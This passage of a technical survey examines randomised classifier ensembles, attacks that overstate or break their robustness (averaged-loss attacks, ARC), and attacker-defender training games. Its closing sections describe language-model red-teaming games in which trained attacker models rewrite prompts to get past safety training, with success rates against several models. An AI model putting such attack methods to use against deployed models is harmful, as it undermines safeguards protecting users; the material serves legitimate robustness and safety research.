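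This expression is smooth in $\lambda$ and approaches the highest candidate loss as $\alpha$ goes to 0. In the experiments, the candidates came from five short PGD runs and $\alpha$ was 0.001. At this value, a candidate whose loss is 0.01 below the highest has a relative weight of $e^{-10}$, so the expression nearly equals the highest of the five losses. Using it still made training more stable and the networks somewhat more robust in these experiments.

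Meunier and colleagues call the algorithm heuristic. The convergence guarantee for their descent method doesn't apply here, because the networks keep changing and PGD has an unknown error.

They trained one to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. The final test used APGD with two losses, cross-entropy and a margin-based loss called DLR, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The attack followed the gradient of the mixture's average loss. Under this attack, the mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate than ordinary adversarial training, and they lost no accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about 4 times as long with two networks, 8 times with three and 12 times with four, because each additional network needs its own 200 passes over the data and slows each attack step.

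One point is a small gain for an experiment with so few runs. Meunier and colleagues trained each configuration twice and kept the better run. They also chose the best epoch by its accuracy on the test images, which makes all of the results look slightly too good. Choosing the epoch with a weaker attack can also select a less robust mixture. In a trial with five networks, the mixture was most robust to 20-step PGD at epoch 198, near the end of training, but its accuracy under 100-step APGD was 45.3% at that epoch and 47.6% at epoch 101.

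### Updating both players' distributions

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents FRAT, which updates every network in the mixture on every batch. Each network takes a gradient step on the perturbed images, and FRAT updates its probability by multiplicative weights. For example, with a step size of 1, two equally likely networks with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 get new probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38.

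The attacker also randomises, drawing each perturbation with a density proportional to $e^{\bar\ell/\beta}$ instead of searching for the single worst one. Here $\bar\ell$ is the average loss of the classifier's mixtures so far, and a small $\beta$ concentrates the draws on the most harmful perturbations. In practice, FRAT approximates a draw by running PGD and adding a little random noise at every step, so an attack takes about as much compute as ordinary PGD.

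Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised version of FRAT converges to an equilibrium. In this version, both players change their distributions continuously over a time $T$, and the classifier's distribution covers infinitely many networks. The equilibrium gap, for a game with a small bonus for spreading out the attacks, is at most

$$\frac{K+d\,\big(1-\ln d+\ln(a(U+G)T)\big)}{aT}\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(U+G)^2\,T\;+\;\frac{c}{T}.$$

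The network has $d$ weights. $\gamma$ sets how fast they move, and $a$ sets how fast probability shifts between networks. $U$ is the largest possible loss, $G$ limits how steeply the loss can change, and $K$ and $c$ depend on the starting point. If $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, the gap shrinks as $1/T$, up to a logarithmic factor.

This condition on $\gamma$ keeps each network's weights almost fixed. They can move by at most $\gamma GT$ over the whole run, and the second term contains the same product $\gamma T$, so whenever the bound is small, the weights have barely moved. The theorem therefore describes how probability shifts towards good networks in a starting distribution that already covers every possible network, not how training improves those networks. The actual algorithm has two to four networks and depends on gradient steps to improve them. Its attacker also responds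 only to the latest mixture, because Xie and colleagues shortened the history to a single step to save computation.

Their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, follow the settings of Meunier and colleagues. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under both APGD attacks combined, for two, three and four networks in that order.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
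| Adversarial training, one network | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| Algorithm of Meunier and colleagues | 47.3 / 47.3 / 47.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 / 24.2 |
| FRAT | 48.5 / 48.9 / 49.4 | 23.9 / 24.9 / 25.5 |

Xie and colleagues didn't reproduce the one-point gain on CIFAR-10, though they found a gain of that size on CIFAR-100. FRAT with four networks gained 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. The time per step on CIFAR-10 grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, at about 2, 3 or 4 times that of ordinary adversarial training.

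They also tested the pair of networks that Pinot and colleagues proposed. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.3% under APGD with cross-entropy, the highest of any method, but 45.2% under the margin-based version, the lowest. The pair had been trained on attacks that also used cross-entropy.

In an experiment with linear classifiers in two dimensions, Xie and colleagues gave the two descent methods of Meunier and colleagues 20 random classifiers and let them adjust only the probabilities. Both did much worse than the methods that also train the classifiers, and their results varied a lot with the initial draw. Their guarantee covers only the best mixture of the classifiers they are given, and here that mixture was poor because the classifiers were poor.

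Neither study compares its mixtures with networks trained separately and then drawn at random, so we can't tell whether joint training helped or whether any four networks would have done as well.

### Adding one network at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag included this baseline when they tested their own method, BARRE. It is a form of boosting, in which each new classifier compensates for the weaknesses of the earlier ones. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. After that, BARRE repeats these steps:

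1. Copy the latest network, add the copy to the mixture and give all members equal probability.
2. For each batch, attack the whole mixture, including the new network, and update only the new network on the result.
3. Every few epochs, recompute the probabilities of all members.

Their theorem for two classifiers explains the design. An even mixture's risk, $(r_1+r_2-s)/2$, is lower if the second network has a low risk $r_2$ and if the attacker has to choose between the two networks on a large share $s$ of inputs. The second network should therefore be robust by itself and have different weaknesses from the first. If the attack did not target the new network, training could produce one that is easy to fool, which would raise $r_2$.

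For up to three networks, BARRE finds the probabilities by checking the short list of candidates from the theory. For four or more, it uses a descent method similar to that of Meunier and colleagues, but with error counts instead of losses and a step size that shrinks as $1/t$. The proven convergence rate is slow. With four networks and 10,000 rounds, the bound on the excess risk is about 0.23 even for the best initial step size, compared with 0.04 for the constant step that Meunier and colleagues use. Since the search starts from equal probabilities and keeps the best mixture it finds, its results in practice may be much better than the bound.

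BARRE resembles the classifier's half of the double-oracle algorithm because it keeps old networks in the mixture unchanged. But it doesn't store attacks or compute a mixture for the attacker, so although it estimates the current mixture's risk, it gives no lower bound on the risk a better mixture could achieve.

Dbouk and Shanbhag tested BARRE on ResNet-20, MobileNetV1 and ResNet-18, in increasing order of size. They used the standard budget of 8/255 and ARC, an attack designed for randomised ensembles. The mixtures have four members for ResNet-18 and five for the others. In the "independent" column, each member got ordinary adversarial training from a different random start. MRBoost is an earlier boosting method meant for ensembles that average their outputs, but here its networks are drawn at random.

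| Network | Dataset | One network | Independent | MRBoost, random draw | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | CIFAR-10 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.04% | 21.11% |
| MobileNetV1 | CIFAR-100 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 25.95% | 27.53% |
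| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 25.65% | 26.93% |

BARRE has the highest figure in every row. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it gains 3.4 points over a single network, while independently trained networks gain 2.7. Across all six rows, independent networks achieve between 56% and 93% of BARRE's improvement. BARRE's lead over them ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 points. Some of it could be noise, since each CIFAR-10 figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points.

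In the tests of Xie and colleagues, four ResNet-18 networks trained jointly with FRAT gained 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, less than four independently trained networks gained here. The attacks and training settings differ, so this doesn't prove that joint training is worse, but it does make it important that FRAT was not compared with independently trained networks.

Dbouk and Shanbhag scored two MRBoost ensembles with both equal and optimised probabilities, which isolates the effect of the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, optimising them raised robust accuracy from 48.05% to 48.91% for MobileNetV1 and made no difference for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.2 and 1.6 points. The optimal solution for MobileNetV1 on CIFAR-10 dropped the fifth network and gave the other four equal probability. Optimising the probabilities therefore matters mostly when one member is much weaker than the rest.

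The gains are small because adversarially trained networks tend to fail on the same perturbations. With two ResNet-18 networks, BARRE reached 50.51% on CIFAR-10. If the second network was as robust as the first, the formula for two classifiers gives $s=3.6\%$, so the attacker would have had to choose between the networks on only about one image in 28. The GaME pool contains very different kinds of defences, and a perturbation made for one fooled another only 22% of the time on average, which helps explain why mixing gained more there. However, the attacks in that pool were also weaker relative to the mixture.

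### Random draws, averages and larger networks

The usual alternative to drawing one network at random is to run all the networks and average their outputs. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE, which uses a random draw, with MRBoost with averaged outputs. With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 52.13% for BARRE and 52.15% for MRBoost. BARRE needs 1.1 billion operations per image, compared with 4.4 billion for MRBoost, because it runs only one network.

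The fourfold saving slightly overstates BARRE's advantage, because MRBoost had already reached 52.15% with three networks and its fourth added nothing. MRBoost also classified 85.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.5% for BARRE. It always gives the same answer for a given image, so repeated attempts don't help an attacker as they do against BARRE.

The comparison with a single larger network is a better argument for random draws. Five MobileNetV1 networks trained with BARRE reached 49.91% on CIFAR-10, and a single ResNet-18 reached 48.72%. The mixture uses 312 million operations per image, less than a third of what the ResNet-18 needs. Averaged ensembles lack this advantage, since Dbouk and Shanbhag found that a larger adversarially trained network can match MRBoost in both robustness and amount of computation. A random draw therefore suits a device that has enough memory for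 several small networks but can't run a large one, provided that attackers can't retry without penalty.

Some more recent ensemble methods don't solve a game. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) study randomised classifiers and ensembles as a defence against evasion attacks. *CEAR* (2026) describes an ensemble whose members train on noisy images and vote on the label. It also adds noise to the networks' outputs to hinder gradient-based attacks, which can raise robust accuracy under those attacks even if the harmful perturbations still exist. But *CEAR* also extends the verification method of randomised smoothing to ensembles. Verification gives a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within a certain budget, which a test with ARC or APGD can't provide.

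## Re-tests of randomised classifiers under stronger attacks

The mixtures in the previous section beat a single adversarially trained network by roughly one to five percentage points on CIFAR-10. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported a much larger gain from boosted adversarial training (BAT), which seemed to raise robust accuracy from 42% to 55% with only two networks. This gain disappeared two years later when BAT was re-tested under a better attack.

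### Boosted adversarial training

BAT applies the theorem that a second classifier can correct the first where the best attack has moved the data. The developer trains the first network with ordinary adversarial training and uses PGD to perturb all the training images to fool it. The developer then trains the second network on these images, but never on attacks against the second network itself. For each prediction, the system uses the second network with a small probability and the first otherwise.

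In the main results, the mixture used its second network with probability 0.2. Under 100-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, the mixture's accuracy was 55% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42% and 26% for a single adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by two or three points.

Pinot and colleagues tested the defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one tailored to it. The attack followed the gradient of the probability-weighted average of the two networks' losses, so random draws added no noise to the gradient.

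Even so, the published figures contain a warning sign. Suppose the attacker ignores the second network and runs PGD on the first. If the first network is as robust as the single network in the comparison, the mixture is right on at most

$$0.8\times 42\%+0.2\times 100\%=53.6\%$$

of the images, even if the second network never makes a mistake. The attack on the whole mixture left an accuracy of 55%, so an attack on the first network alone would have been stronger. Rounding can't account for the difference.

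### Why an attack on the average loss can fail

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explained what had gone wrong. (They call the old attack adaptive PGD, or APGD. It is not the APGD of earlier sections, which adjusts its step size, so "averaged-loss attack" is a clearer name.) Their analysis starts with two-label linear classifiers, where classifier $i$ has the score $w_i^\top x+b_i$ and predicts its sign. If the mixture uses classifier $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, the gradient of the average cross-entropy is

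$$-y\sum_i \alpha_i\lambda_i w_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the probability that classifier $i$ assigns to the wrong label. A single classifier with the weights $\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$ would have a gradient in the same direction. Each step of the attack is therefore an ordinary PGD step against a blended classifier, which may be quite unlike any classifier in the mixture.

Suppose two equally likely classifiers both classify an input correctly, and the input is 0.8 from each decision boundary. The shortest paths to the two boundaries are 120° apart, and the attacker can move the input by up to 1. Each classifier's score is the input's distance to its boundary, negative once the input has crossed it.

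| Perturbation | Score of $f_1$ | Score of $f_2$ | Average cross-entropy | Classifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.37 | None |
| Straight towards the boundary of $f_1$ | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.52 | $f_1$ |
| Halfway between the two routes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | None |

The attacker can make the mixture wrong half of the time by moving the input across either classifier's decision boundary. The averaged-loss attack moves it towards the point halfway between the two boundaries and fools neither classifier, so the mixture looks perfectly robust. More computation wouldn't help, because that point already maximises the average cross-entropy.

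This depends on how steeply the scores change. If they changed five times as steeply, the perturbation aimed at $f_1$ would have the higher average loss. But an attack that starts from the original input would still move in a direction halfway between the two gradients, because they have equal magnitude.

Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if, whenever all the classifiers are right on the original input and some perturbation fools at least one of them, the attack finds such a perturbation. They prove that the averaged-loss attack is inconsistent using two classifiers with opposite weights, whose gradients cancel exactly at the original input, so an attack that starts there never moves. This counterexample alone is fragile, since an attack that starts slightly to one side does not get stuck. The example with the 120° angle is more worrying because maximising the loss itself leads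 to the wrong perturbation.

There had been a warning before BAT. In 2019, Perdomo and Singer wrote in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. They replaced cross-entropy with a reverse hinge loss, which for linear classifiers is

$$\max(0,\;y\,(w_i^\top x+b_i)).$$

The attacker minimises the weighted sum of these losses. Each loss is zero once its classifier is wrong, so the attack cannot reduce the sum by pushing the input further against a classifier it has already fooled. If some perturbation fools all of the linear classifiers at once, gradient descent brings the sum arbitrarily close to its minimum of zero.

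They tested the idea on five undefended ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all five had classified correctly. An attack on the averaged networks left the most accurate of the five with 55% accuracy. The new loss reduced this to 36%, and a randomised attack built by repeating the procedure with multiplicative weights reduced it to 24%. However, the reverse hinge loss wouldn't solve the 120° example, where no perturbation fools both classifiers and the sum of the two losses is again lowest halfway between the routes.

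### One classifier at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag's replacement is ARC (attacking randomised ensembles of classifiers). For linear classifiers, ARC goes through the members of the mixture once, starting with the most probable. For each member, it adds a step to the perturbation along the shortest path to that classifier's decision boundary, then rescales the result to the budget. If the budget is enough to reach the boundary, the step is large enough to fool the classifier whatever the earlier perturbation was. ARC keeps the new perturbation only if it doesn't raise the mixture's expected accuracy.

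To see why ARC is consistent, suppose all classifiers are right at first and at least one has a boundary within reach. When ARC gets to that classifier, either it has already fooled another one, or its next candidate fools this one. Either way, the mixture's accuracy falls below 1, and ARC never accepts a change that would raise it. In the 120° example, ARC fools $f_1$ on its first visit and finds the correct error rate of one half.

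Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so ARC approximates each network by a linear function near the current input, takes a limited step and repeats. The proof doesn't cover this version.

### BAT under the new attack

For the re-test, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained new BAT pairs with five architectures. They chose the probabilities by a grid search using the averaged-loss attack, which gave the second network a probability of about 0.1. This matches the 90-to-10 split discussed earlier, while the original results used 80 to 20. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step attacks with a budget of 8/255.

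| Architecture | One network, PGD | Mixture, averaged-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

The mixtures gain 9 to 15 points under the old attack but are 3 to 6 points worse than the single networks under ARC. The paper that introduced MRBoost also broke BAT in the same year, as Dbouk and Shanbhag noted in their later work on BARRE.

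The table is slightly unfair to the mixtures because it compares a single network under PGD with a mixture under ARC, and ARC is a little stronger than PGD even against single networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag's appendix gives the single networks' results under ARC for four datasets. They use ResNet-18 with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, and ResNet-20 with a budget of 8/255 for the other three.

| Dataset | One network, PGD | One network, ARC | Mixture, averaged-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
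|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |
| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |

When BAT and a single network face the same attack, BAT scores only one or two points lower on the first three datasets. The claim that these mixtures are more vulnerable than a single network is therefore weaker than the first table suggests, but the mixtures still show no gain. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of using each network and measured the result with ARC, always using the first network worked best.

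On SVHN, the mixture seems to beat the single network by 3 points even under ARC, but this can't be right. The second network had a robust accuracy of 0%, so the attacker can fool it on every image. ARC failed to fool the first network on 49% of the images. On those, the attacker can still fool the second network, which leaves an accuracy of 0.9 if the first network has a probability of 0.9. On the other 51%, the attacker can fool the first network, which leaves at most 0.1. The mixture's robust accuracy is therefore at most

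$$0.9\times0.49+0.1\times0.51\approx0.49,$$

and no other choice of probabilities could raise this limit above 0.5. ARC left an accuracy of 0.52, so it missed some perturbations.

The same calculation would have shown, without any new attack, that the 61.10% on CIFAR-10 was too high. PGD alone was enough to show that robust accuracy was at most 45.66% for the first ResNet-20 and 0% for the second, so the mixture's couldn't be more than 46.5%. Anyone who tests a mixture can make this check by attacking each member separately.

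### More restarts made the old attack weaker

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tried restarting the averaged-loss attack from random points on the ResNet-20 mixture. Robust accuracy was 61.10% without a random start, 62.80% with one random start and 62.95% with ten. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, robust accuracy rose slightly too, from 69.21% to 70.14%.

This happens because the attack keeps the restart with the highest average loss, which isn't necessarily the one that causes the most errors. In the 120° example, suppose one restart ends at the perturbation that fools $f_1$ and another ends halfway between the routes. The attack keeps the second because its loss is 0.55, compared with 0.52 for the first. If the attack instead kept the restart that fools the mixture most often, extra restarts could never weaken it, though they might all still fail to fool the mixture.

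### Mixtures of networks with different weaknesses

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested DVERGE, a training method that gives each member of an ensemble different weaknesses. Their mixture chose uniformly at random among three ResNet-20 networks that DVERGE's developers had trained on CIFAR-10. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations that targeted another network, but perturbations that targeted the network itself fooled it completely. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the mixture's robust accuracy was 43.36% under the averaged-loss attack and 14.88% under ARC.

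The theoretical limits don't imply this result, since under them three networks with a risk of 1 each can form a mixture with a risk of only $1/3$. ARC found many perturbations that fool several of the networks at once. At 14.88% accuracy, the average perturbed image fools about 2.6 of the three networks. So networks can resist each other's adversarial examples and still share many weaknesses. These shared weaknesses may not show up in tables like those of Sharma and *MTDeep*, which contain only attacks on one network at a time.

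Training methods that push the members' gradients apart can further weaken the averaged-loss attack even if the networks are no more robust, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel in the average. ARC also outperformed this attack on mixtures from two other diversity methods, ADP and TRS, with a large difference for TRS.

The two attacks gave much closer results for networks that had each received ordinary adversarial training from a different random start. Eight such networks, tested with an $\ell_2$ budget, gained less than 3 points over one, but this small gain persisted under the ARC attack. BARRE's gains are also more credible than BAT's because its developers measured them with ARC.

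### Perturbations that ARC misses

ARC lacks the old attack's advantage in fooling several similar classifiers at once. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) compared the two attacks on pairs of linear classifiers in the plane, varying the angle between their boundaries. Neither attack was better at every angle.

ARC fails if we change the earlier example so that the two routes are 90° apart and both boundaries are 0.7 away. A perturbation halfway between the routes moves the input 0.707 towards each boundary, which is just enough to fool both classifiers. The averaged-loss attack finds this perturbation. ARC first moves straight towards the boundary of $f_1$, then adds such a large push towards $f_2$ that $f_1$ classifies the input correctly again. It ends with an error rate of one half, although the true worst case is 1.

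Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore ask for more than consistency. They call an attack maximal if no allowed perturbation fools every classifier the attack fools and at least one more. Neither of the older attacks is maximal, even for linear classifiers.

Their own attack builds up a pool of fooled classifiers. It starts with the most likely classifier and then tries to add the others one by one. For each candidate, it minimises the sum of the reverse hinge losses of the pool and the candidate. If the sum reaches zero, all of these classifiers are fooled and the candidate joins the pool. Otherwise, the attack drops the candidate and returns to its previous perturbation. It handles both examples, fooling $f_1$ and dropping $f_2$ at 120°, and fooling both at 90°.

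For linear classifiers, the attack is maximal if the inner search runs long enough. With two classifiers it also finds the highest possible error rate, but with more it may choose the wrong set of classifiers to fool. For example, it might fool one classifier that is used with probability 0.4 when another perturbation would fool two others that are used with probability 0.3 each. Since the problem is NP-hard, no efficient method is likely to avoid all such mistakes. In experiments that included real datasets, the new attack was better than the older ones at fooling several classifiers at once. An evaluator can also run all three attacks and keep the most harmful perturbation for each image.

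### Consequences for a reported equilibrium

BAT trains a classifier, finds an attack on it and trains a second classifier in response. This resembles the first steps of the double-oracle algorithm, in which the attacker's oracle would next respond to the mixture of the two classifiers. An accurate oracle would find that the second network is easy to fool, and the algorithm would continue.

The averaged-loss attack, a natural choice for this oracle, underestimated the risk of the ResNet-20 mixture by at least 20.4 points. With an error of that size, a measured equilibrium gap of 0.02 would mean a true gap of at least 0.22. The developer might stop and report a risk of 0.39, although the risk measured with ARC was at least 0.59.

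A weak oracle also distorts the mixture. In the re-test, the old attack led the grid search to give the second network a probability of 0.1 instead of zero. If the algorithm had continued, it would have trained the next network on perturbations from the same weak attack, and any network that made the gradients harder to follow would have looked like an improvement.

If Aung and colleagues tested DONAS-AT as a mixture, its 4.4-point lead over AdvRush under PGD-100 is small compared with the errors above. Meunier and colleagues also attacked the average loss, as did Xie and colleagues, and both groups reported gains of only one or two points. Their errors are probably smaller than for BAT, since all their networks received adversarial training, but a re-test with ARC would be needed to confirm the gains.

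### Current practice

Researchers now expect developers to test their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in 2020, most of which had already faced an attack described as adaptive. BAT had also faced such an attack. An adaptive attack can still fail if it optimises the wrong quantity, so it needs testing on cases with known answers, such as a few linear classifiers.

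For single networks, AutoAttack has become a common standard. A table in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022), the MRBoost paper, shows why. It compares training methods for a large network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 53.75% | 50.13% |
| TRADES | 54.80% | 51.92% |
| MART | 55.49% | 50.85% |
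| AWP | 57.08% | 53.67% |
| GAIR | 58.97% | 44.04% |

GAIR is the most accurate method under PGD and the least accurate under AutoAttack. Its accuracy falls by 15 points between the two attacks, while the other methods' accuracy falls by 3 to 5. These networks are deterministic, so PGD can fail even without randomisation.

AutoAttack also misses some perturbations. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, by Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, introduced a new way to choose which wrong label an attack aims for. Existing attacks choose it by the network's confidence in each label, whereas MALT's method is based on the assumption that the network is almost linear over medium distances. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack had succeeded and on some others, and ran five times as fast.

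RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness when they make a prediction. Its reason, quoted by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, is that such defences often "only make gradient-based attacks harder but do not substantially improve robustness". Past cases support this caution. A defence based on random changes to the image won a competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, and other researchers later broke it. BaRT, two versions of which were in the GaME pool, had impressive results on ImageNet, but a stronger attack broke it three years later.

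The rule also excludes mixtures of a few networks, although they are easier to test than most random defences because an evaluator can run every member on a perturbed image and calculate the exact probability of an error. The ranking therefore doesn't show how mixtures compare with the leading single networks, but the differences are probably large. In the tests of Robey and colleagues, the best single network had 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, while BARRE's best mixture had 52% under ARC. The single networks were larger and, in several cases, trained on extra images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. It suggests, though, that size and data have contributed far more to robustness than mixing has.

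A certified bound for a given mixture holds for every attack within the budget, so a stronger attack within that budget cannot overturn it. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) uses solvers that search all possible cases to prove that a set of classifiers is robust. It makes this search possible by showing that an optimal randomised attack needs only a limited number of different perturbations. The problem is NP-hard, so the approach is difficult to extend to large networks. Randomised smoothing works even for ImageNet networks, but its standard guarantee applies to $\ell_2$ budgets.

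Certifying each network separately isn't enough to show that mixing helps. If two equally likely networks have certified accuracies of 40% and 50%, we know only that the mixture's robust accuracy is at least 45%, which is less than the 50% guaranteed for the better network alone. To prove a gain, a developer would have to show that on many images no single perturbation fools both networks.

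## Experiments with learned attackers and defenders beyond image classification

Image experiments rarely report an equilibrium gap, although the double-oracle guarantees are about that gap. In network security and in safety training for language models, researchers have run similar games in which both players learn their best responses by reinforcement learning. Only one of these studies reports the gap, and it seems to measure it only among the models it has already trained. Some of the studies compared different kinds of training opponents, which the experiment on classifier architectures did not do.

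### A simulated computer network

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses the double-oracle algorithm in CyGym, a simulator of attacks on company networks. At each of 100 steps, the attacker and the defender both choose devices and what to do to them, such as running an exploit or changing a configuration. Neither player sees the whole network. The attacker receives a reward $r$ and the defender $-r$. A pure strategy is a neural network that turns observations into actions.

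MetaDOAR extends an earlier method, DOAR, which trains each best response with two neural networks, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates the long-run reward of each one. Checking actions on every device takes a lot of computation in a large network, so MetaDOAR first ranks the devices. It turns device $i$ into a vector $z_i$ and the current observation $o$ into a vector $h(o)$, computes the score $z_i^\top h(o)+b$, and passes only the highest-scoring devices to the actor and critic. The default setting selects 4 devices out of 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's estimates and reuses them in similar situations.

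Ignoring a device costs reward if the best action was on that device. Suppose this loses at most $\Delta$ in long-run value at any one decision. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total loss is at most

$$\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\dots=\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the experiments $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound is $100\Delta$. The bound assumes a perfect critic and leaves out errors from reused estimates. Nobody knows $\Delta$ for the trained system, so the theorem gives no numerical limit on how far the oracle is from a true best response.

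The baselines were DOAR itself, two general methods for training several agents, and three hierarchical methods. The table gives the average player utility per device at the computed equilibrium.

| Devices | DOAR | Best other baseline | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 2.27 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

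MetaDOAR has the highest figure in every row, but each comes from only two training runs, and with ten devices the error bars are about ±23. A bigger problem is that the two players' average utility should be zero in a zero-sum game, but it's positive for MetaDOAR at every network size. Perhaps the rewards in the simulator aren't exact opposites. If so, a higher average doesn't mean that the network is safer or that the players are closer to equilibrium. Playing each method's defenders against every other method's attackers would have been more informative.

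Lanier and Vorobeychik show, as evidence of convergence, that the payoff with 1,000 devices levels off after about three iterations. They don't report an equilibrium gap, which can be large even when the payoff is flat, as in Zhang and Sandholm's number-naming game.

The evidence on computing requirements is better, at least against the general multi-agent methods, which ran out of memory with 20,000 devices. The comparison with DOAR is less clear, because MetaDOAR is consistently faster according to the paper's conclusion but typically on par according to its appendix. Ranking the devices to limit the candidates doesn't seem to do much harm. With 1,000 devices, the total utility was 138.7 with 3 candidates and 135.1 with 150.

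### A population of language models

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get around it. A related attack, prompt injection, hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), developers commonly run an automated attacker against the initial model, then train the model on the attacks the attacker finds. In game terms, each player responds once, and the attacker never responds to the retrained model.

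*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the version of double oracle that trains networks as best responses. The two models, each with three billion parameters, talk for three rounds. The first prompt comes from a dataset written by people, and the attacker writes the other two. A separate model scores how toxic each answer is. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for varied attacks, and the defender's reward is the negative of that sum.

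During training, the success rate of the human-written prompts fell from 52% to 1%, while that of the trained attackers ended at about 10%. The attackers also worked on larger models they hadn't trained against. By the third round, the attacker from iteration 12 succeeded 56% of the time against OpenChat, a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 19% for an attacker trained against one fixed defender. The figures were 13% and 3% against the largest Llama 2 model. But the attacker from iteration 5 did no better than the one trained against a fixed defender on five of the eight models tested.

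Ma and colleagues are unusual in reporting exploitability, the total that both players could gain by deviating, which equals the equilibrium gap in a zero-sum game. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 toxicity-score units in 15 iterations. However, their definition seems to allow deviations only to models already in the two populations. By that definition, an exact equilibrium of the payoff table for those models would have an exploitability of 0 at every iteration, even if a new attacker could easily beat it. Their pseudocode calculates exploitability for equal mixtures of the stored models, so the decline may only mean that equal mixtures got closer to that equilibrium.

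They could have estimated the real gap with little extra computation, because every iteration already trains a new attacker against the old defenders and a new defender against the old attackers. The difference between the payoffs in those two matches is an estimate of the gap, though weak oracles can make it too low.

### Rewritten prompts and learned judges

An image attacker has a budget $\varepsilon$ that limits changes to the picture and is meant to keep it looking the same. Text has no good equivalent, since changing one word can reverse a request, while rewriting all of it can preserve the meaning. Most of these studies start from a seed prompt, harmful or harmless, and reward the attacker only if another model classifies the rewritten prompt as having the same intent. Some also penalise the attacker for text that differs too much from ordinary writing.

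Finding a strong attack is harder too, because words can't change by small amounts along a gradient. *SecPO* (2026) reports that the fastest gradient-based attacks take about one GPU-minute per example, so a single pass over 50,000 examples would take about 35 days on one GPU. A trained attacking model writes prompts much faster. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that models with their safety training removed make poor attackers, but a model trained to attack over several turns succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three defenders.

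The payoff also changes. Images in a dataset come with correct labels, so counting errors is simple, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and in these games a learned judge scores it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to every prompt is safe according to this judge. If the judge gives negative scores to unsafe responses and 0 to a plain refusal, the defender can guarantee 0 by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least 0. At equilibrium, the defender's expected score on every prompt is at least this value, and therefore at least 0.

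*MAGIC* (2026) argues that this guarantees safety only on average. For example, a model that earns 0.5 for each of nine good answers and −1 for one harmful answer still averages 0.35. *MAGIC* has the attacker move first and gives a theorem that covers every response the equilibrium defender might produce.

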